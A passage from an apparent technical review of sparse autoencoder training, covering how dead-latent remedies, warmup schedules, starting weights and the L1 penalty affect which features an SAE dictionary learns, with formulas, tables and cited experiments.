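$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

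Both sides describe the same activation with the same two latents active, and each latent fires on the same inputs as before. Only the direction of the specific latent has changed. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the old and new directions have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which is 0.71 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.55 for $\lambda = 1.5$. With the usual threshold of 0.7, a researcher would count the latent as shared in the first case and as missing in the second.

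TopK only limits how many latents are active, so it favors none of these versions, whereas an L1 penalty does distinguish between them because any $\lambda$ above zero increases the total activation. This may partly explain why SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest more generally that extra constraints leave fewer nearly equivalent solutions for training to reach.

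## What do resampling and auxiliary losses for dead latents do to the dictionary?

Several methods revive dead latents or keep latents from dying. Each lowers the number of dead latents in at least some networks, and several steer the revived latents toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. There is much less evidence on whether these methods change which features the dictionary contains, because most tests measure only the loss and the number of dead latents.

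### Why latents die

A latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. If $z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ is the latent's value before the ReLU, the gradients of the reconstruction error on one input are

$$\frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\partial e_i} = -2\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]\;x, \qquad \frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i\,(x-\hat{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. Both gradients are zero when the latent is off, and so are those of the L1 penalty. In the worked example at the start, latent 1 had a value of −1 on the activation (3, 4), so that input would change neither its encoder vector nor its decoder direction. A latent with a negative value on every input is stuck. In a TopK SAE, so is a latent that is sometimes positive but never among the k largest.

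A working latent can die during training. The L1 penalty lowers a latent's activation every time it fires. Templeton, Batson and Henighan, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, suspect that the penalty often switches latents off before their directions become useful. Bricken and colleagues observed more dead latents with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training, and found that the number also depended on the optimizer.

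Many other latents are dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The difference comes from entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly the same on every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that entry gets +10 from it on every input and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

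In general, if $\mu$ is the mean activation and the biases start at zero, a latent's value splits into a constant and a part that varies with the input:

$$z_i = e_i\cdot\mu + e_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of the entries' standard deviations. For a random encoder vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the constant part is roughly normal with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the varying part has standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over 100,000 inputs, the varying part should peak at about 4.26 of its standard deviations. The latent never fires if the constant part is more negative than that peak is positive, which has probability

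$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a TopK SAE with $m$ latents, a latent has to clear the kth-largest value instead of zero, and the probability is about $\Phi(t_k - 4.26/\gamma)$, where $t_k$ is the point that a share $k/m$ of a normal distribution exceeds. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give these shares of dead latents before any training:

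| γ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

The formulas assume normally distributed activations, so they somewhat overestimate the share of dead latents in layers where rare inputs produce extreme values. They still rank layers well by that share. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 when "dead" meant never rising above zero and 0.89 when it meant never reaching the top k.

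Training can undo this damage, but slowly. Many SAEs subtract the decoder's offset $c$ from the input before encoding it, so a latent whose values are all negative can revive if $c$ moves toward $\mu$. In artificial data with γ of 5 or less, $c$ moved about 99% of the way to $\mu$ within 200,000 steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had moved only 50–70% of the way after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead. Latents that were positive but outside the top k recovered much faster, because the live latents learned to lower their own activations, which let others enter the top k.

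This mechanism matters most outside language models. Simon and colleagues managed to train an SAE without dead latents on every language model they tried. But very large SAEs on language models can still have many dead latents (65% in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet), so a large mean isn't the only cause.

### Resampling copies badly reconstructed inputs

Bricken and colleagues gave their dead latents new weights at four points during training, in these steps:

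1. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder direction.
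5. Point the encoder vector the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the latent's bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for all these weights.

The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire only weakly at first, so that it disturbs the rest of the SAE as little as possible.

Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on a few inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs have a loss of 1 and ten have a loss of 10. The ten high-loss inputs have a total weight of 10 × 10² = 1,000, equal to all the others combined, so about half of the new latents go to 1% of the inputs. Because the loss already contains a squared distance, an input twice as far from its reconstruction is 16 times as likely to receive a latent, if we ignore the sparsity penalty.

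Some of these hard inputs presumably contain rare concepts that the dictionary lacks, which is why resampling favors them. But the error isn't divided by the length of the activation vector, so long vectors also tend to have large errors and can be chosen even when they contain nothing new. Each new latent's direction is also a copy of the whole activation, so it starts as a mixture of every feature present on that token, including those that other latents already represent. Later training can separate the mixture, and Bricken and colleagues ran 900,000 of their 1 million training steps after the last resampling.

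They report that resampling lowered the loss and produced more latents of the kind they usually found interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. However, they say they based their training choices on intuition and anecdotal evidence, not rigorous ablations. Resampling caused spikes in the loss, which is one reason to raise the learning rate gradually again after a reset. Training diverged if they resampled too often.

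The weights given to resampled latents may matter a good deal. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, gave dead latents random weights, and about 60% of the latents then fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In a comparable SAE from Bricken and colleagues, 4% were dead and 7% fired that rarely. Nanda suggested that the simpler resampling might explain the difference, but the two SAEs also came from different networks. Resampling remains in use, and Mendoza-Smith (2026) applied a resampling rule to every SAE compared in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*.

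### Ghost gradients

Ghost gradients train dead latents continuously instead of resetting them. Anthropic introduced the method in January 2024 for latents that had not fired in the last 2 million tokens. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A second pass uses only the dead latents and replaces their ReLU with an exponential:

$$g = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} \exp(z_i)\, d_i, \qquad L_{\text{ghost}} = s\,\left\| r - \frac{\|r\|}{2\|g\|}\, g \right\|^2.$$

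The fraction scales the dead latents' output to half the length of the residual, and $s$ makes the extra loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction error. Training treats both factors as constants. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative value gets a gradient.

Every input contributes to this loss, but those with large residuals contribute most, so the method also favors badly reconstructed inputs. Unlike resampling, it trains latents on the part of an activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which gives features the SAE already reconstructs well less influence on the new directions. However, several dead latents could move toward the same direction because they all train on the same residual.

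In Anthropic's first report, SAEs trained this way had few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live latents. The method took about twice as much computation.

A month later, Conerly reported in the February notes that a bug in Anthropic's code had marked every latent as dead for an initial period, so the extra loss had trained the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly also reported that the method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and that the team didn't understand well why or when it helped.

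Google DeepMind's interpretability team then replicated ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling. The method became competitive when the team multiplied the extra loss by the share of latents that were dead, though they still saw no compelling reason to switch. This correction may help because the formula sets the dead latents' total output to half the length of the residual, however many are dead. If 10,000 latents are dead, each supplies a small part of that output, but a single dead latent supplies all of it and gets a far larger gradient. Anthropic's bug may have helped for the same reason, since it spread the extra gradient over the whole dictionary early in training.

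By March 2024, Anthropic reported that bug fixes and other changes had made several of its earlier improvements unnecessary. In April, it wrote that it used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training and neither method lowered the loss. But more than 1% of latents were dead in the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic published in May.

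The April notes also mention that the setup from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which included resampling, often produced many nearly identical latents in large dictionaries. Resampling could cause this by copying similar high-error inputs into many latents. But the new setup differed in many other ways, including the sparsity penalty and the starting weights, so one can't attribute the duplicates to resampling alone. The team said that it had aimed only to lower the loss, and that the loss is not the ultimate goal.

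### AuxK

The most common repair in recent work is AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with TopK SAEs for language models. It also trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, but it keeps the ReLU. On each input, the dead latents with the largest values produce a reconstruction $\hat{r}$ of the residual $r$, and AuxK adds a multiple of $\|r-\hat{r}\|^2$ to the SAE's loss. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses at most 384 dead latents for this when activations have 768 dimensions, and shrinks the extra loss in proportion when fewer than 384 are dead. This scaling is much like the correction that Google DeepMind made to ghost gradients.

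The gradient for a dead latent's decoder direction is $-2f_i(r-\hat{r})$. It grows with the residual, so the worst-reconstructed inputs again have the most influence. But AuxK can't train a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input, because the ReLU sets its gradient to zero.

Simon and colleagues examined the consequences in artificial data. As live latents lower their activations and make room in the top k, some latents fall below zero and get stuck there. AuxK prevents many of these later deaths because it gives latents outside the top k a useful direction before they fall. It doesn't noticeably speed up the change in the offset $c$, so it barely helps latents that were negative from the start. On layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, where γ is about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off. When γ is large, AuxK therefore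 mostly helps latents that start out pointing toward the mean activation, and many of those pointing away from it stay dead.

AuxK can also hide differences between SAEs. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's value before the bias is the inner product of its encoder vector and the activation, so it grows with the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced this with a cosine similarity multiplied by a learned power of the length. In their main comparison, on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents and AuxK on, both kinds of SAE had 0.0% dead latents and explained 77% of the variance. They then turned AuxK off in smaller runs with 16,384 latents:

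| Network and layer | Dead, standard SAE | Dead, cosine SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

On Gemma-2-2B without AuxK, 54% to 69% of the standard SAE's latents died, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.1% of the cosine SAE's. The Qwen3 runs without AuxK used smaller dictionaries and a tenth as much data as the main comparison, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't isolate the effect of AuxK exactly. Still, a researcher who looked only at dead latents and explained variance in the main comparison would have concluded the two encoders were equivalent.

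Their dictionaries were very different. Naihin and Stambler matched latents that fired on the same tokens and had similar decoder directions. Only 13% of the standard SAE's live latents had a counterpart in the cosine SAE. The standard SAE's unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the longest quarter of activation vectors. To test for recognizable concepts, they picked the latent that best predicted each label in eight text datasets. The average accuracy was 81% for the cosine SAE and 67% for the standard one.

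AuxK might have contributed to the standard SAE's many length-sensitive latents, though this is speculative. On the longest quarter of inputs, the SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. The residuals were therefore at least 8.5 times as long as the inputs, and AuxK would have trained dead latents mainly on those residuals. However, the cosine SAE also used AuxK and did not develop the same pattern, and Naihin and Stambler have good evidence that the inner product is the main cause. Matching the latents of two standard SAEs, one trained with AuxK and one without, would show whether AuxK also contributes.

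### The pre-activation loss

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly and colleagues describe a repair that doesn't use the reconstruction error. Their SAEs use JumpReLU, with a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. They add a small penalty whenever a latent is off:

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|d_i\|.$$

(The notes print the latent's activation in place of $z_i$, but the name "pre-act loss" fits the value before the threshold.)

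On every input where the latent is off, this term lowers the threshold, raises the latent's bias and moves the encoder vector slightly in the direction of $x$. If the latent is off on almost every input, these small movements add up to a shift toward the mean activation. The latent tends to fire first on inputs that were already close to its threshold or that resemble the average, and the reconstruction error starts to train it only after it fires. The term is not designed to favor badly reconstructed inputs and may favor typical ones.

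The term might also make rare latents fire on some inputs that lack their feature. A latent that fires on one token in a million gets this upward push on all the other tokens, while the sparsity penalty holds it back only where it fires. The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty, which limits the effect but doesn't rule it out. Conerly and colleagues call the term extremely helpful against dead latents, but they give no figures and say that they haven't extensively tested each part of their setup separately.

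### Mean-centering

Simon and colleagues recommend preventing latents from dying instead. If the offset $c$ starts at the mean activation, the constant part of each latent's value disappears, so its values are spread around zero whichever way its encoder vector points. In practice they use the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the activations, because it works better on some models. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023, but the Anthropic setups of April 2024 and January 2025 start the offset at zero.

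Before training, centering reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Centering doesn't assign latents to any particular inputs. Without it, the latents that survive the start of training mostly point toward the mean, so centering removes this skew from the SAE.

Centering doesn't prevent all latents from dying. Naihin and Stambler also started $c$ at the geometric median in their SAEs, but most of the standard SAE's latents still died without AuxK. On the genomic model Evo1, 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centering, because 99% of the variance in the model's activations lay in four of 4,096 directions, and only latents aligned with those four could reach the top k.

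Simon and colleagues eliminated dead latents on Evo1 with whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally along all their main directions. This probably changes the dictionary more than centering does. After whitening, an error in a direction that barely varied before adds as much to the loss as an error in one of the four dominant directions, so training pushes the SAE to use latents for patterns that barely affect the ordinary loss.

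### Evidence about the features themselves

Simon and colleagues also measured whether centering changes which features an SAE finds. They took 187 biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, and counted a concept as captured if at least one latent detected it accurately (with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7). On the middle layer of ESM3, they found:

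| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts captured without centering | Concepts captured with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Having more live latents probably explains only part of this. If about 75% of the latents in the largest uncentered SAE were dead, as in the paper's training runs on this layer, it had about 2,000 live ones. The smallest centered SAE had about as many live latents but captured 100 concepts, compared with 73 for the uncentered one.

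The number of dead latents is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In the same layer, normalizing and rescaling each activation vector before training reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than the uncentered SAE, in which about 75% of latents were dead.

In artificial data with γ = 40, where the true directions are known, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between the SAE's directions and the true ones was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. This is strong evidence that the starting offset can determine whether an SAE finds the true directions. But γ = 40 is extreme, and centering had little effect on dead latents in low-γ models such as GPT-2 and Pythia.

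The most direct evidence on auxiliary losses comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on activations generated from 16,384 known features. These SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first 128 latents alone, and also from the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set, which encourages them to put common, general features first. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent on the full SAE's reconstruction error. A dead latent among the first 128 would then train on the small error left by all 4,096 latents, even though it is meant to help the first 128 reconstruct the whole activation.

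Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each group of latents its own auxiliary loss, based on what the SAE had missed up to that point. The resulting SAEs had fewer dead latents and scored better on quality, most clearly when few latents were active per input. Because the features were known, this is better evidence than a lower loss would be. However, having more live latents can by itself let an SAE recover more features, and the comparison doesn't show which features the new loss added.

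Their benchmark also includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time and never had dead latents. These SAEs had the highest explained variance of the types tested but recovered the true features poorly.

Resampling also caused the brief jump in agreement between seeds that Liu observed on the small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The MMCS reached 0.888 at epoch 10, well above the eventual 0.73 for TopK SAEs, and then fell below the level of runs without resampling. Resampling may have copied many of the same badly reconstructed inputs into the dictionaries of different runs. This overlap would be likely if the resampling followed Bricken and colleagues' procedure, because the task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The copies would agree before the SAEs had learned much, and further training would make them less similar.

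The later fall suggests that resampling had a lasting effect on the dictionary and made it less reproducible, at least in this small network, but it doesn't show which features changed. To find out, one could train two SAEs from the same seed with different methods for handling dead latents, match their latents, and check whether the unmatched ones fire on rarer or worse-reconstructed inputs. None of these studies reports that comparison for resampling, ghost gradients, AuxK or the pre-activation loss, so the claim that these methods bias the dictionary toward hard inputs is so far mostly an inference from how they work.

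## Do warmup schedules and starting weights change which features appear?

Starting weights can change which features appear. In one experiment on GPT-2, setting the starting direction of a single latent replaced most of the latents ranked as most important to the network. There is no comparable evidence for warmup schedules, because researchers have judged them by the loss and the number of dead latents.

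### Why the path matters

Training can stop at a poor solution because the loss has many local optima. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) construct an example with two latents in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), appear one at a time at strength 1. The SAE has no biases and keeps only its largest activation. Latent 1 has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), and all of latent 2's weights are zero.

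Latent 1 fires at strength 1 on both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 per feature, or 1 in total, whereas giving each feature its own latent would bring it to zero. A small change to latent 2 has no effect because latent 1 is still selected for both inputs. As long as it is, both reconstructions lie along a single direction, and no choice of weights gets the total error below 1.

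Now suppose the data and loss function stay the same, but the encoder vectors start at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), with each decoder direction a copy of its encoder vector. Latent 1 has the higher activation on the first feature and latent 2 on the second, so each trains on one feature and the error falls to zero.

A schedule could also free the stuck SAE. If the SAE kept two activations early in training and latent 2 had a small positive encoder weight, latent 2 would fire alongside latent 1, and the remaining error would begin to train it. A warmup doesn't change the loss that applies at the end of training, so it can affect the features only by changing the path the weights take during training.

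### The schedules

Anthropic described one full recipe in April 2024 and another in January 2025. Here n is the number of entries in an activation vector and m is the number of latents:

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, weighted by decoder length | tanh of four times the same quantity |
| Penalty strength | Rises from 0 to about 5 over the first 5% of steps | Rises from 0 to about 20 over the whole run |
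| Learning rate | Falls linearly to 0 over the last 20% of steps | Same |
| Decoder at the start | Random directions of equal length, about 0.1 | Random entries between −1/√n and 1/√n |
| Encoder at the start | The decoder's transpose | The decoder's transpose times n/m |
| Encoder biases at the start | 0 | Each latent fires on a share 10,000/m of inputs |

The January dictionary takes shape mostly under a weaker penalty than the one that applies at the end of training. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough measure of how far the weights can move. In the January recipe, the penalty gets within 10% of full strength only in the last tenth of training, when the learning rate is falling from half its normal value to zero. Less than 3% of the sum is left by then. In the April recipe, about 94% of the sum falls after the penalty has reached full strength.

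While the sparsity penalty is near zero, the loss does little to favor using few latents, and many dense solutions reconstruct the activations well. Raising the penalty slowly lets latents learn useful directions before it pushes their activations strongly toward zero. It may also let training settle into a dense solution that the penalty must then make sparser. Either effect could change which latents survive, but this is an inference from the loss, and neither set of notes tests it.

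A recipe can also change the penalty's shape over time. In the penalty $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$, p = 1 gives the L1 penalty, and p close to 0 roughly counts the active latents. At p = 0.5, the push toward zero is ten times as strong on an activation of 0.01 as on an activation of 1, whereas L1 pushes equally on both. Starting at p = 1 and lowering p gradually gives weak latents time to grow before the push on them strengthens.

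For SAEs that keep the k largest activations, the equivalent is to start with a large k. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes this for a network trained on images of handwritten digits. With k = 15 from the start, the first few passes through the data assigned individual units to groups of training examples, much as a clustering algorithm would. Later training reinforced those units and left the others unadjusted. To address this, the paper lowers k linearly from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and then holds it there. This schedule was meant to keep units from dying, but the description also suggests how the units reinforced early in training could determine what a dictionary represents.

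Learning-rate warmup has a more mechanical purpose. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a blog post about SAEs on a one-layer transformer, recommends raising the learning rate from a tenth of its normal value to the full value over 1,000 steps, both at the start of training and after each resampling of dead latents. Most SAE recipes use the optimizer Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Resampling resets both to zero for the new weights. If the optimizer's step counter keeps running, the size estimate recovers much more slowly than the average. With Adam's usual settings and a constant gradient, the first update is then about 3.2 times the learning rate, and later ones reach more than six times the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth offsets these oversized updates.

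The final learning-rate decay probably matters least for which features appear, because small steps late in training let the weights settle into the nearest optimum and are unlikely to move them to a distant one. But decay could affect whether borderline features appear in the January recipe, where the penalty keeps rising as the learning rate falls.

### Starting weights and biases

If the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, each latent begins by detecting the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its first activations tend to reduce the error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that this initialization substantially lowered the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small. Together with AuxK, which the paper introduced, the initialization accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

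The scale of the starting weights also matters in large dictionaries. With zero biases and random decoder directions of length $\ell$, about half of the latents fire on a given input, and the first reconstruction is on average

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{\ell^2 m}{2n}\, x.$$

If an SAE has 5 million latents, decoder vectors of length 0.1 and activations of 4,096 numbers, its initial output is about six times as large as the activation it should reconstruct. Anthropic noted in April 2024 that the starting error grew with the dictionary size. The later recipe prevents that growth by including the factor n/m, where n is the number of values in the activation and m is the number of latents.

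The later recipe also sets the starting biases from a sample of data. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each latent starts by firing on about 7.6% of inputs instead of about half. A large mean activation adds a constant to each latent's value, and Simon and colleagues traced early latent deaths to that constant. Because each latent gets its own bias, the biases cancel the constant, which should prevent those deaths. Anthropic considers this step important for avoiding dead latents.

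A lower starting firing rate may also make latents specialize sooner. A latent that fires on half of all inputs trains on a broad mix of them, while one that fires on 1% trains on the inputs most aligned with its random starting direction. I expect the latent that fires less often to keep more of its starting direction, but Anthropic reports no comparison of features.

### One starting direction in GPT-2

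*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides the clearest causal test of starting weights. In the middle layers of many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous on certain tokens. In the layers Delisle and Tan studied, this puts 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

An SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent or with several. Suppose the component's direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 0). One latent pointing along (1, 0) reconstructs it at strength 3. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also reconstruct it exactly, at strength 2.5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions have zero error as long as k allows two latents, and a TopK SAE doesn't penalize the second for its larger total activation. Delisle and Tan call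 latents that each cover part of the component "tiles".

The GPT-2 SAEs, with 3,072 latents and k = 64, had a median of 65 tiles, and different seeds produced different tiles. Tiles also dominated the ranking of latents by importance, meaning how much setting a latent to zero worsens the network's predictions. Only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run.

Delisle and Tan then started one latent's decoder direction along the first principal component, left it free to move, and changed nothing else in the recipe. Over ten seeds, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose to 68%. The shared starting direction could make that one latent match across runs, but this accounts for at most one of the 50. The rest of the increase must come from other latents, which moved into the top 50 once the tiles were gone. Doubling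 the dictionary size instead left the number of tiles almost unchanged, at 64.

The new starting weights made reconstruction worse, raising the unexplained share of the variance outside the first principal component from 14.9% to 16.5%. A team that chose starting weights by reconstruction error would therefore have rejected the ones that gave more reproducible results. The experiment covers one layer of one network with an extreme dominant direction, so it shows that a small change to the starting weights can matter a great deal, but not that it usually does.

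Some starting values have little effect. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each latent has an extra learned parameter, called persistence, that sets its timescale. Five ways of choosing its starting value, including constants as far apart as 0.1 and 0.9, led to a median persistence between 0.134 and 0.142 after training. This compares whole distributions, so individual latents could still have ended with different values in different runs.

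### Different starts compared with different data orders

A seed often sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) separated the two with eight training runs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Each run trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32 on about 200 million activations. Six runs differed in both starting weights and data order, and the other two differed only in data order.

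Li also compared attribution graphs, which record how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. To score agreement between two runs, Li translated the first run's graph into the second run's latents and measured how much of the second run's graph it reproduced, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Measure | Different starts | Same start |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions with a match above 0.9 (layer 3) | 20% | 30% |
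| Encoder vectors that one vector in the other run closely reproduces (layer 4) | 12% | 26% |
| Graph score, matching latents one to one | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Graph score, combining several latents | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The starting weights clearly still mattered at the end of training. But reordering the data was enough to reduce agreement between the two runs that began with identical dictionaries to 30%, even though each run shuffled the activations only within blocks of a million. Paulo and Belrose had already found that different starting weights lead to different dictionaries when the data order is the same. So neither the starting weights nor the data order alone determines the dictionary.

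Agreement between runs with different starting weights rose over training, while agreement between the two runs with the same starting weights fell. The two levels might eventually meet, which would mean the starting weights have no lasting effect on the overlap, but they were still well apart when training ended. These percentages aren't comparable with those from most of the comparisons described earlier, which used several times as much data and a threshold of 0.7.

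The gap between the columns is 0.13 when latents must match one to one and 0.07 when several can combine to replace one. This suggests that starting weights affect how an SAE divides a region of activation space more than which regions it covers, which fits the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

Only one pair of runs had the same start, which is the main weakness of the comparison. The one-to-one scores for the other runs all lie between 0.220 and 0.222 when averaged by source run, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a score of 0.35. Repairs for dead latents are also unlikely to explain it, because no SAE had more than three dead latents at any recorded checkpoint.

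### Do decoder directions stay near their starting values?

Korznikov and colleagues propose that SAEs depend more strongly on their starting weights. They suspect that SAEs undergo "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random starting weights produce most of the improvement in the loss and the decoder directions barely move. In a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to where they began. After 10% of training, explained variance was 0.82 and the directions were still close to their starting positions, but the paper reports their similarity inconsistently, as near 1.0 in a caption and near 0.8 in the text.

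These measurements show that reconstruction improves before the directions have moved far. They cover one SAE and only the first tenth of its training, so they don't show where the directions end up.

Another of their experiments suggests that many decoder directions move further. When they forced every direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its start, explained variance fell from 0.852 to 0.789. The constraint would have changed nothing if the directions had stayed that close without it.

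Agreement between seeds is also hard to reconcile with fully lazy training. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random starting directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.14 to any given direction, an angle of 82 degrees. To reach a similarity of 0.95 to that direction, a latent has to turn by at least 64 degrees, leaving it with a similarity of at most 0.44 to its own starting direction. Latents that reappear nearly unchanged in many independently started runs must therefore have moved far from their starting directions in most of those runs.

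Lazy training, in which weights barely move from their starting values, could still describe the latents that don't reappear in other runs. Rare latents train on few inputs, and they are also the least reproducible. One could test this by plotting the similarity between each latent's starting and final directions against the share of other runs in which it reappears. If the latents that rarely reappear are mostly those that hardly moved, their directions depend more on the random starting weights than on the network being studied.

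### The missing experiment on warmups

No published study appears to vary only the warmup and compare the resulting features. The blog post on one-layer SAEs comes closest, as it includes runs with and without learning-rate warmup. The runs with warmup did better on L0 and on loss recovered, which measures how well the network still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces its activations. As the post acknowledges, these metrics don't necessarily capture how interpretable or useful an SAE is. Paulo and Belrose list ablations of k, dictionary size, training length and architecture, but not of any schedule.

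A change in the features may not show up in the loss. Anthropic's April 2024 notes report that, in some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 term by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%.

One could measure the effect of penalty warmup by training twenty SAEs, each with its own seed. The sparsity penalty would ramp up over the first 5% of training in ten of them and over the whole run in the other ten. The network, text, dictionary size and learning-rate schedule would stay the same. One would adjust the final penalty until both groups had the same L0, because a longer ramp leaves the full penalty less time to act, and a difference in sparsity could itself change the features.

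Detecting an effect of the ramp requires several runs with each ramp. Li's reshuffled runs diverged without any change of schedule, so a single pair of SAEs with the same seed and different ramps would probably disagree even if the ramp had no systematic effect. With two groups of runs, we can check whether matches are rarer between the groups than within them, and whether particular latents appear in nearly every run of one group and almost none of the other. If the ramp had no effect, a latent that appears in exactly ten of the 20 runs would have only a 1 in 184,756 chance of appearing in precisely the ten with the short ramp.

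The same design would work for learning-rate warmup, decay or a gradual reduction of k.

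## How do the sparsity rule and the dictionary size decide which features appear?

An SAE can often describe an activation accurately in several ways, and the sparsity rule and dictionary size determine which one gives the lowest loss. Changing either can make a latent miss some cases where it should fire, mix several features into one latent, or replace two latents with a combined one. Researchers have produced these effects on artificial data with known features and found signs of them in language models, so the evidence for them is better than the evidence for the effects of warmups. Many of these errors lower the loss, so longer training won't remove them.

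### How an L1 penalty shrinks activations

Take one latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and an input on which its feature has strength $x$. If the latent's activation is $a$, the loss with an L1 penalty is

$$L(a) = (x-a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

The derivative, $-2(x-a)+\lambda$, is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the loss only rises as $a$ grows from zero, so zero is the best choice:

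$$a = \max\!\left(0,\; x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 4$ per unit of activation, a feature of strength 10 gets an activation of 8, and one of strength 1.5 gets an activation of 0. For the stronger feature, an activation of 10 would reconstruct the input perfectly but incur a penalty of 40. An activation of 8 gives a squared error of 4 and a penalty of 32, for a lower total of 36.

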